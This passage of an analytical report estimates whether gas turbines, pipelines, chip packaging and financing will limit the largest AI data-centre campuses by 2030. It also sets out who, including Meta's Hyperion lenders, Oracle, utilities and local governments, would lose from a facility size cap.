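SpaceXAI got its generators quickly partly by renting them. According to SemiAnalysis, the rental company Solaris had 600 MW of turbines, with about 400 MW serving SpaceXAI, and SpaceXAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book. A rival couldn't do the same with Solaris. SpaceX has since agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion and has ordered another $925 million of turbines for delivery through 2029.

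New large turbines are much harder to get. GE Vernova, the biggest Western maker, lets customers reserve a slot in its factory schedule before they place an order. Its firm orders and slot reservations together rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By the end of June 2026 they had reached 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

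In that last quarter, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW and signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations, according to Jaffe (2026). At 3 GW a quarter, it would need almost ten years to clear its backlog. The company plans to produce 24 GW a year by 2028. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take just under five years, which is consistent with deliveries in 2031. Industrial Info Resources' November headline, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*, suggests that demand has eased slightly, but not that the queue has shortened.

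Siemens Energy has given different accounts of how far ahead its gas turbine production is sold out, probably because one includes reservations and the other counts only firm orders. In April 2026 Jessica Jensen, one of its regional sales executives, said that production was sold out and that the company was filling orders for 2030–31, according to Womack (2026), *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*. In June its head of investor relations told analysts that it was "booked out" only until fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company had about 60 GW of firm orders in March, but expected 90 to 100 GW of total commitments, including reservations, by the end of September. The company also said that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling very quickly.

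The June statement therefore seems to describe firm orders across the whole company, while Jensen was describing what a new American customer could get. A buyer without a reservation should plan for delivery in 2030 or 2031, though buyers who already have one may get turbines in 2028 or 2029. They might also sell their place in the queue to a campus that needs it more. Siemens Energy reports that customers will pay extra for early delivery, especially for data centres, because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency".

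### Smaller machines

Builders who can't wait for a large turbine can buy many smaller generators. The costs below are rough installed prices from late 2025, and current quotes may well be higher.

| Equipment | Typical size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Units for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small industrial turbine | 16–35 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 29–63 |
| Converted jet engine | 30–50 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 20–33 |
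| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 50–330 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | About 3,000 |
| Battery | 1–2 MW | $500–1,000 | Stores power only |

Converted jet engines are popular because they start within minutes and some fit on trailers. SpaceXAI's permanent permit includes eight 50 MW machines from ProEnergy, which builds them around the cores of old airliner engines. Piston engines are smaller, so keeping a few spares costs less than keeping a spare turbine. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, which makes air permits easier to get, but they cost about twice as much. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, planned to reach a production capacity of only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

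Batteries don't generate power, but they are useful alongside gas turbines, which handle sudden changes in demand badly. A training cluster's power draw can jump or fall within seconds as its chips start and stop together. Colossus 1 has 119 Tesla Megapacks, totaling about 120 MW.

Even at these prices, power is a small part of what a campus costs. Colossus 2 had about 1.4 MW of turbines for every megawatt of IT power. At $2,000 per kilowatt, those turbines would cost $2.8 million per megawatt of IT power, or about 7% of the site's capital cost, so doubling their price would make the whole campus only about 7% more expensive. Fuel is also a small cost. At $4 per million British thermal units, a plant the size of Southaven's would burn roughly $300 million of gas a year, while the campus it supplies cost $35.8 billion.

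### What five or ten gigawatts would require

The next table applies Colossus 2's ratio of turbines to IT power to much larger sites. One billion cubic feet of gas a day carries about 12.7 GW of heat, so the gas needed is:

billion cubic feet a day = GW of electricity ÷ efficiency ÷ 12.7

The lower gas figure assumes an efficient plant that turns 60% of the heat into electricity, and the higher one assumes simple turbines at 38%.

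| | 5 GW of IT power | 10 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 7 GW | 14 GW |
| Number of large turbines (380 MW each) | 19 | 37 |
| Number of turbines of the average size at Southaven | About 320 | About 640 |
| Share of GE Vernova's planned yearly output | 29% | 58% |
| Gas at full output, billion cubic feet a day | 0.9–1.5 | 1.8–2.9 |
| Share of Texas's record demand, if on the grid | 8% | 16% |

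The 7 GW of gas turbines needed for a 5 GW site is a lot for one customer but not for the industry. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, of which 70 to 80 GW would meet ordinary demand, such as replacing coal plants. That leaves 30 to 50 GW a year for data centres and other extra demand. The site would take between a seventh and a quarter of that amount for one year.

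SpaceXAI already has a good part of that. It had 1.3 GW running at Southaven in May, has a permit for another 1.2 GW of permanent generators, and has ordered five large turbines totaling 1.9 GW from the South Korean maker Doosan. Together at one campus, this equipment could support about 3 GW of IT power. Some of the temporary turbines will probably leave when the permanent ones arrive, but the company would still have most of what it needs to get well past 2 GW.

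Gas pipelines could become the bigger difficulty, though that depends more on a campus's location than on its size. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to southern Virginia, can carry 2 billion cubic feet a day. A 5 GW campus would use roughly half to three-quarters of that, and a 10 GW campus could need more than all of it. Construction of the pipeline began in 2018, and it opened only in 2024 after years of lawsuits. In Texas, the slightly larger Matterhorn Express pipeline delivered its first gas only about two and a half years after its developers decided to invest in 2022.

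Another problem is that if a fault disconnects a very large site, the grid suddenly has too much power and its frequency rises. Texas engineers have worked with a limit of about 2.6 GW on the load that the grid could safely lose at once. Two 2.5 GW campuses in different places would be easier to accommodate than one 5 GW campus, unless the larger one had its own generators or its operator could prove that it would never disconnect all at once. This is one of the few limits that apply to the size of an individual site rather than to the total number of data centres.

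To have a 10 GW site by January 2030, an owner would have to gather 14 GW of generation in three years, but large turbines ordered by a new customer would arrive in 2030 at the earliest. The owner could buy other companies' turbine reservations or install hundreds of small turbines, but it would also need a major gas pipeline, and all of it would have to be on time. A 10 GW site by that date therefore looks very unlikely. A 5 GW site is difficult but feasible for a company that already has turbines on order and builds where gas is plentiful.

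### China's advantage

China has far fewer of these problems. It added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with roughly 50 GW in the United States. Much of it was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but the difference is still very large. China's state-owned grid companies also build long high-voltage lines faster than American utilities do, and the government can direct new data centres to regions with spare electricity, such as Inner Mongolia.

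A Chinese company could therefore probably get 5 GW to one campus sooner than an American company could, but it would get much less computing from that power. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's campus in Horinger, 5 GW would support about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Even 10 GW would support only about 4.8 million, fewer than Meta's Hyperion is due to have on 2 GW. Horinger has only 170 MW, which suggests that a shortage of electricity isn't keeping Chinese sites small.

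China's main advantage is cheap and plentiful power, and a cap on each facility's megawatts would remove that advantage. Without a cap, the advantage would start to matter a great deal if Chinese chips caught up, and the largest site might no longer be in the United States.

### A limit on size, or a higher price

The evidence suggests that power supply won't stop the largest site from reaching about 5 GW by 2030. It will make the site somewhat more expensive and push it towards places with spare gas, permissive regulators or a utility willing to build for it. The company most determined to have the largest site can outbid others for turbines, so data centres as a whole could easily run short of electricity while the largest one kept growing. A company could instead spread the load over several campuses, but at this size it would do so for convenience, not because a single site was impossible.

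Above 5 GW, power supply starts to look like a real limit, at least for this decade. An 8 GW site, the top of the range for January 2030, would need about 11 GW of generation, and its owner would have to secure most of the equipment by the end of 2027. A site of 16 or 17 GW, which the current trend implies, would need more than 22 GW of generation, or nearly a year of GE Vernova's planned output.

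Legal or political decisions could tighten the limit sooner. A court could rule that trailer-mounted turbines need permits from the first day, which would probably delay the fastest builders by several months to a year. Regulators could respond to public anger over electricity bills by refusing to connect large loads, which would push more builders off the grid and lengthen the queue for turbines.

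This evidence gives only limited support for delaying a 2,000 MW cap. A power shortage probably wouldn't keep sites below that size, since SpaceXAI alone has enough turbines running, permitted or on order to power a larger one.

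## Whether chip supply will slow the largest sites

A company that can power a 4 GW campus still has to fill it with chips. The best guess is that the largest site in January 2030 will have about 12 million H100-equivalents, eight times what Colossus 2 has now. Chip factories already can't meet demand. As with electricity, though, an industry-wide shortage limits the largest site only if its owner can't get chips ahead of everyone else.

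### Wafers, memory and packaging

An AI chip's logic dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, do the calculations. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the dies hold data and feed it to them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate HBM production. In the last step, called advanced packaging, the manufacturer joins the dies and the memory on a layer of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC also controls nearly all advanced packaging, through its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

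A shortage at any production step holds up the whole chip. In 2025 the shortages were in packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. They could try to outbid phone makers for more wafers, but they could gain little packaging capacity or HBM this way because they already used almost all of it.

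TSMC has expanded packaging quickly since then. The figures up to 2025 are midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, and the later ones come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

| Date | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 14,500 | – |
| End of 2024 | 37,500 | 2.6 times |
| End of 2025 | 70,000 | 1.9 times |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.4 times, if reached at the end of the year |

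Packaging was probably still the tightest constraint on chip supply in late 2026, with wafers close behind. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the company's CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By then TSMC was making up to 175,000 wafers a month with its 3-nanometre process, which many new AI chips use, but *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reported that this still wasn't enough. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that wafers and packaging were both in short supply in September.

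The main shortage can differ between chip designers. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, was mainly short of wafers in December. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* also lists packaging, optical parts and circuit boards as limits. Memory is scarce and expensive. According to Epoch AI, it rose from 52% of designers' spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

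### One site's share of world supply

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, despite these shortages, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but this could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had just started shipping.

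The record size for a single site has grown 3.3 times a year, while world chip sales have grown 2.5 times a year. If both rates held, the largest site would grow by about a third each year relative to world sales (3.3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.32). How much this matters depends on the largest site's share today, which varies with whether the site is compared with one quarter's sales or with all the chips in the world.

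For sales, the starting point is the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents, which Voronoi gives as 65.5% of the total for the main designers, so the total was about 4.5 million. At Epoch AI's growth rate:

quarterly sales in H100-equivalents ≈ 4.5 million × 2.5^t

where t is the number of years since that quarter. This gives about 11 million for the last quarter of 2026 and 33 million for the whole year.

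The installed stock is all chips sold, less those that have worn out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Adding 2026 sales, and allowing for late-2025 chips that the January figure may omit, brings it to about 50 million. This slightly overstates the number running, because some chips don't yet have a building to house them and a few old ones are no longer in use.

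| | December 2026 | January 2030, if both rates hold | January 2030, best guess for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site (million H100-equivalents) | 1.5 | 58 | 12 |
| World sales in the latest quarter (millions) | 11 | 176 | 176 |
| Site as a share of one quarter's sales | 13% | 33% | 7% |
| World stock (millions) | 50 | 850 | 850 |
| Site as a share of the stock | 3% | 7% | 1.4% |

Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so today's 3% could be 2% or 4%.

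Comparing a site with one quarter's chip sales overstates its demand on supply, because owners fill a campus over a year or more. Colossus 2 grew by about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 4% of that year's sales. If both trends held, the largest site would need about 8% of the chips sold in 2029, and it would not be as large as a whole quarter's sales until around 2034.

In the best-guess case, the largest site doubles each year, while chip sales grow faster. Its share of the world's chips would therefore shrink, and chip supply would limit it less over time.

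Sales growth might slow, though. During 2025 and 2026, packaging capacity grew about 1.9 times a year while computing sales grew 2.5 times, so designers got about a third more computing from each packaging wafer every year. If that continues but TSMC only doubles its packaging capacity by the end of 2028, sales growth would fall to about 1.9 times a year. The world stock in January 2030 would then be about 500 million, and a site with 12 million would have 2.4% of it. Even if chip output stopped growing today, the stock would reach about 190 million, and the same site would have 6%. The 58 million that the trend implies would then be nearly a third of the stock, more than any company could plausibly put in one place.

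One large buyer could easily obtain six percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 14% each on average. Google's chips alone could fill a record site. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has in total.

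### New chips in old buildings

A site can also gain computing capacity without adding buildings or power if its owner replaces old chips with newer ones that do more computing per watt.

Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia probably did not measure this in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's projection for the Shackelford campus, which will have newer chips than Abilene, implies a gain of 2.1 times. The next table applies both figures to Abilene.

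| Chips in Abilene's 824 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Blackwell, as now | 1.0 million |
| Newer chips, at Shackelford's projected ratio | 2.1 million |
| Rubin, at Nvidia's claimed ratio | 5.5 million |

A cap of 1,000 MW would not restrict this growth, since Abilene would stay at 824 MW. A cap of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would, because even the modest upgrade would put the site about 40% over the limit. But inspectors would have to count the chips, because the roofs and cooling equipment could look unchanged in satellite images.

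Negotiators who preferred a limit in megawatts could lower it every year to offset gains in chip efficiency. With efficiency rising 40% a year, they would have to cut the limit by about 29% a year. Owners who hadn't replaced their chips would then have to switch some off, even though their computing capacity hadn't grown.

Replacing old chips with new ones probably won't produce the largest site before 2030 unless something stops owners from expanding. AI chips last several years, and while they are scarce, an owner gets more computing by putting new ones in a new building and keeping the old ones running. A power shortage or a cap in megawatts would change this, since replacement would be the only way left to grow. The old chips would still work, so Oracle could move Abilene's million H100-equivalents to another campus below the cap.

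### The largest site outside the United States

Chip supply is a much tighter limit in China, where US export controls restrict imports of both advanced chips and the machines for making them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Colossus 2 alone has nearly 1.7 times Huawei's output for the year. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made supplies, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

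Huawei's own campus in Horinger shows the effect on a single site. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI expects the campus to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents now to 141,000 in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million. Horinger's power would double to 351 MW, but its computing capacity would fall from about 5% of the largest site's to 4%. Only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district reportedly have equipment in them, as one would expect if chips were harder to get than buildings.

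Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The AI developer DeepSeek is planning a bigger site, of roughly one gigawatt, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for the site, to serve users rather than train models. Each chip does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so 160,000 of them come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

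Filling the whole gigawatt would be much harder. It would take about 560,000 of these chips at the power per chip that Epoch AI expects in Horinger's next building, and Huawei will probably make only around 320,000 in 2026. The finished site would have about 280,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

China could build a larger site by concentrating its chips. Its companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in the Chip Briefing newsletter's *Weekly*. If the government sent all of Huawei's 2026 output to one campus, that campus would have about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity, but other Chinese developers would get almost nothing from Huawei.

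Looser export controls would change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that China could build some of the world's largest AI data centres if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to it in 2026. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100, so three million would be enough to fill two sites the size of Colossus 2.

For now, the largest site outside the United States is more likely to be in a country that can buy American chips. In June Epoch AI expected DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October, and Stargate UAE to reach 2 million in January 2028. A facility cap of 1 million H100-equivalents would not require any known Chinese site to shrink.

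### Fewer giant sites, but not smaller ones

Chip supply is unlikely to stop the largest site from reaching 4 GW by January 2030, and it probably wouldn't stop an 8 GW site either. It will mainly limit how many companies can have a site that large. Five sites with 12 million H100-equivalents each would take 7% of the world's chips if sales kept growing at the present rate, or about a third if output stayed flat. Even then, the richest buyers could fill their campuses while others waited.

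Higher prices wouldn't deter those buyers. TSMC has reportedly considered charging 20% more for packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Packaging is about 15% of an AI chip's component cost, so the increase would raise that cost by only about 3%.

The bigger risk for the owner of a record site is depending on the wrong supplier. Nvidia and Apple get most of TSMC's advanced capacity, according to Chen, and Amazon has recently secured more for its own chips. A campus built around Broadcom's chips might have to wait longer. Broadcom and its financial partners plan more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If Broadcom delivers only half of that, the two companies would still have enough for a 4 GW site, though they would have to leave other sites short of chips.

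A late chip generation could also delay the next record for computing capacity at one site by a few quarters without delaying the record for power. If Rubin chips arrived late, an owner could still open the same building on time with Blackwells, but it would have about half the computing capacity. A long interruption at TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be far more serious, because no other company could replace their output before 2030. Even then, an owner could enlarge its biggest campus by moving chips from its smaller ones.

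## How gigawatt campuses are paid for and who would lose from a cap

A campus with 4 GW of IT power, the best guess for the largest site in January 2030, would cost about $150 billion at today's prices. Even the richest companies now raise part of such sums from outside investors. Lenders, utilities and local governments could therefore lose money from a cap, as could the companies that run the largest sites.

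### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. The research firm Bernstein estimated $34.6 to $39.5 billion in October 2026, depending on the chips, according to a summary by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. Bernstein's estimate is per gigawatt of facility power, so it is equivalent to about $40 to $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

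The table breaks down Bernstein's highest estimate, which is for a site with Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The first two rows come from multiplying Bernstein's per-rack prices by the 3,557 racks that fit into a gigawatt.

| Part of a 1 GW site (facility power) | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $14.1 billion | 36% |
| Memory, networking and other computing hardware | $12.7 billion | 32% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
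| Electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Total | $39.5 billion | 100% |

The cost of any power plants that a utility builds to supply the campus is extra. These estimates also change quickly. In June, Bernstein put the same gigawatt at about $47 billion, largely because it expected memory to be much more expensive, as Bu Shuqing (2026) reported for Wallstreetcn. Nvidia's figure in 2025 was $50 to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

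Most of a site's running cost is hardware depreciation. Writing off the whole $39.5 billion over six years costs the owner $6.6 billion a year, while electricity costs about $1.3 billion a year even at a high price. Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt of IT power at $8.5 billion, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. An owner who had to switch off part of a campus would save on electricity but would still have paid for everything else.

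### Where the money comes from

The largest companies used to pay for data centres mainly from the cash their businesses generate. That is becoming harder because, according to Epoch AI, their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown only 23% a year.

They make up part of the difference by selling bonds and shares. Morgan Stanley expected the biggest cloud companies to borrow more than $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports. In October, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion the same way, according to Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026).

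An AI company can also lease its campus from a separate company, which borrows the money, builds the site and owns it. The AI company then pays rent instead of taking on the debt directly.

Loans secured on chips work in a similar way. In October 2025, SpaceXAI arranged about $12.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion of equity for a company that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and lease them to SpaceXAI for five years. *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, puts the lenders' return at about 12.5%. That is high for a secured loan, but the chips securing it may be worth little in five years.

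Long purchase contracts make much of this borrowing possible, since a developer with a signed customer can show lenders where the repayments will come from. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $238 billion of contracts it couldn't cancel, mostly for cloud capacity and infrastructure (Meta, 2026). It had also promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of capacity from one cloud provider if the provider couldn't sell it to others. Meta's total has since risen to $349 billion, according to BTW Media.

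### Meta's Hyperion

In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to build and own the Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture's budget is about $27 billion for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, according to Meta (2025). It doesn't include chips. Epoch AI estimates that the campus would cost $78.2 billion at 2,064 MW, so Meta would need roughly another $50 billion for computing hardware.

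The venture raised around $30 billion, of which about $27 billion was debt and $2.5 billion equity, according to InforCapital. Funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO bought most of the debt, according to their law firm, Clifford Chance (2025). BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of it, Fortune (2025) reported. Some of BlackRock's share is in exchange-traded funds, so ordinary savers hold a little of Hyperion's debt too.

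Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total. The first four years of rent come to $12.3 billion, or about $3 billion a year. The bonds pay 6.58% interest, according to findvalue23, or about $1.8 billion a year on $27.3 billion of debt. The rent easily covers the interest, but four years of it wouldn't repay even half the debt.

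Lenders accepted such a short lease because Meta guaranteed the value of the campus for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions are met, it owes the venture:

payment = guaranteed value − market value of the property at the time

The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time. If it had fallen to $25 billion when Meta left in 2033, and the campus was then worth only $15 billion, Meta would pay the $10 billion difference. Meta pays nothing if the market value is higher than the guaranteed value. Lenders would lose money mainly if Meta couldn't pay. Blue Owl's investors have less protection because lenders are paid first.

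Meta also covers construction costs above 105% of the budget, according to findvalue23, and owes rent even if the buildings are late. Meta puts its maximum possible loss on the venture at $46 billion, compared with the $32 billion its operations generated in the first three months of 2026 alone.

Although Meta owns only a fifth of Hyperion, it carries most of the risk. The arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee started a bidding war among lenders. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning an especially difficult judgement, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

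A facility cap of 1,000 MW would let Meta use slightly less than half of the campus's 2,064 MW. Meta would probably still owe rent on the whole campus until 2033, unless the leases excuse it after a change in the law. The bondholders could keep receiving interest while much of the site stood empty.

Meta used almost the same structure in July 2026 for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds own 80%, the budget excluding chips is $14 billion, and Meta guarantees about $13 billion, according to Meta's announcement with BlackRock (2026).

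### Oracle and the Stargate sites

Oracle has much less cash to fall back on. In late 2025, banks prepared $38 billion of loans to the developer Vantage Data Centers for two campuses that Oracle will use to serve OpenAI, according to findvalue23. The larger loan, $23.25 billion, is for the Shackelford campus in Texas, which is due to have 1,400 MW. At Epoch AI's prices, the computing hardware there would cost about another $36 billion.

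At Shackelford, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays Vantage for the buildings, and Vantage repays the banks. The banks therefore depend ultimately on OpenAI earning or raising enough money, whereas Hyperion's lenders depend on Meta's advertising business. Oracle had already sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and its capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow.

If a 1,000 MW cap applied to Shackelford, OpenAI would get 400 MW less and would presumably want to pay less. Oracle might still have to pay Vantage the full rent and cover the cost of the chips. Meta could absorb such a loss, but Oracle might have to sell shares or cut other projects. Oracle therefore has more reason than Meta to fight a cap, even though its site is smaller.

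### Whether money will run out first

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

A single huge site would take only part of a big company's annual budget. A company that spread the $150 billion for a 4 GW campus over three years would spend about $50 billion a year, less than a quarter of Amazon's 2026 budget and a little over a third of Meta's. An 8 GW campus would need about $100 billion a year, nearly half of Amazon's budget and more than Meta could easily spare.

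The companies' total spending is harder to fund than any one site. The four companies' combined free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) was $62 billion over the past year, down 70%. For Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the third quarter. On Epoch AI's trend lines, published earlier in the year, Google's would not have turned negative until early 2027, and Meta's until the third quarter of 2027. One quarter isn't a trend, and Google's included a European fine, but the companies clearly depend on investors more than they did a year ago.

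Investors have so far been willing to lend. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle made up 4.1% of a leading index of safer US corporate bonds in April 2026, almost double their share a year earlier. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that outside finance, mostly debt, might pay for about half of the industry's expected spending on AI infrastructure, and that lenders could then lose money if AI companies fell in value.

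If credit became scarce, the companies that rely on it most would cut back first. Meta or Amazon could still finish its highest-priority campus by delaying others, as it could if turbines or chips were scarce. Financing therefore probably won't stop the largest site from reaching 4 GW by 2030, unless investors lose confidence in AI altogether. Such a crash could slow the largest site more than anything except a treaty, because it would affect even the strongest companies. But the possibility of a crash is a poor reason to delay a cap, since nobody can say when or whether one will happen.

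### Who would lose

How much anyone loses depends on whether the chips can go somewhere else. If a cap forced an owner to give up 1,000 MW at one campus, the owner could move the hardware, which cost about $26 billion when new, to a smaller site. The buildings, cooling and substations, which cost about $12 billion, would have to stay. Under a limit on the world's total computing, the owner could lose the value of the hardware as well.

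| Group | Possible loss | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of the site's user | Rent and upkeep for unused space | Chips can move to other sites |
| Bondholders | Missed payments, or a lower bond price | Guarantees from companies such as Meta |
| Insurers, pension funds and savers | The same losses, through funds | Each site is a small part of a fund |
| Utilities and their customers | Power plants without enough buyers | Other demand, or a promise by the site's user to pay |
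| Landowners | Sales of land for expansion | Earlier sellers keep their money |
| Local governments | Property tax and building work | Tax breaks mean there is less to lose |
| Chip and equipment makers | Orders for the largest sites | Orders for smaller sites |

Utilities are in a difficult position because a gas plant can run for decades, while Meta's first lease at Hyperion lasts four years. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants Entergy is building for the campus is over budget and that the utility wants approval for seven more. Meta has promised to pay to build ten plants, according to Li Jia (2026) in Wallstreetcn, but *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026) argues that Meta is shifting more of the risk to Entergy's other customers. If a cap cut Hyperion's demand for power, the dispute would be over who pays for the plants the campus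 no longer needed.

Teachers near Hyperion have received bonuses, while some residents have faced eviction, according to *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026). *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* (Hazelwood, 2026) reports that a state senator who helped bring the project to the area later sold land beside it.

In July 2026, Meta raised Hyperion's budget from $10 billion to $50 billion and its planned size to 5 GW. At Epoch AI's prices, a campus that size would cost $150 to $190 billion, so the new budget probably leaves out the chips. Li reports that the campus would bring 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, and would be finished in 2036. But Meta pays no sales tax on servers or building costs, and if it creates 500 well-paid permanent jobs by 2032, it gets an 80% cut in local property tax. The local government would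 therefore lose much less tax from a smaller campus than the $50 billion budget suggests.

Suppliers would lose little from a cap of 2,000 MW if their customers built the same capacity at more sites. Nvidia's gross profit was about 29% of the cost of a data centre in Bernstein's 2025 analysis, and the company would earn it wherever its chips were installed. Makers of substations and cooling equipment might sell more.

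The site owners would pay for that duplication. Arthur D. Little's *As AI rewrites the data center playbook* estimates that a 1 GW campus could cost 15–25% less per megawatt than the same capacity spread over smaller sites. The consultancy advised Meta on Hyperion, so it has an interest in making large sites look attractive. Its estimate also doesn't show that savings continue above 1 GW. A cap of 2 GW might raise costs very little, while a cap of 500 MW could make new capacity noticeably more expensive.

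### From plan to working site

The amount at risk rises sharply when the chips arrive, then falls as they age. The next table applies Epoch AI's cost figures to 1,000 MW of IT power above a cap. It assumes that computing hardware loses its value evenly over six years and buildings over 20, and that the owner can find no other use for the buildings.

| Stage | Value at risk if the chips can move | Value at risk if they can't |
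|---|---|---|
| Land and permits only | Probably under $1 billion | Probably under $1 billion |
| Buildings half finished, no chips | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Just opened | $12 billion | $38 billion |
| Three years after opening | $10 billion | $23 billion |

These figures leave out lost revenue and the costs of moving chips and cancelling orders. A company that orders its chips early could owe billions for them before the building has a roof.

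Investors may commit to a site before much has been spent on it, as they did in El Paso. When Meta and BlackRock announced their venture there, more than 2,300 people were working on the site, but the land and unfinished buildings were worth only about $2.3 billion, compared with a total budget of $14 billion. The venture was raising $12.5 billion of debt. If a cap had stopped the project that day, lenders could have recovered most of what the builders hadn't spent, but two years later the money will have been spent on concrete and cooling equipment.

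This is why a baseline date matters to investors as well as governments. A cap that exempted capacity already running would spare the $38 billion in the third row, but developers might rush to finish construction before the baseline date. A cap that applied only to sites without foundations would cost investors very little, but it would let every campus now under construction reach its full size.

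### Political money

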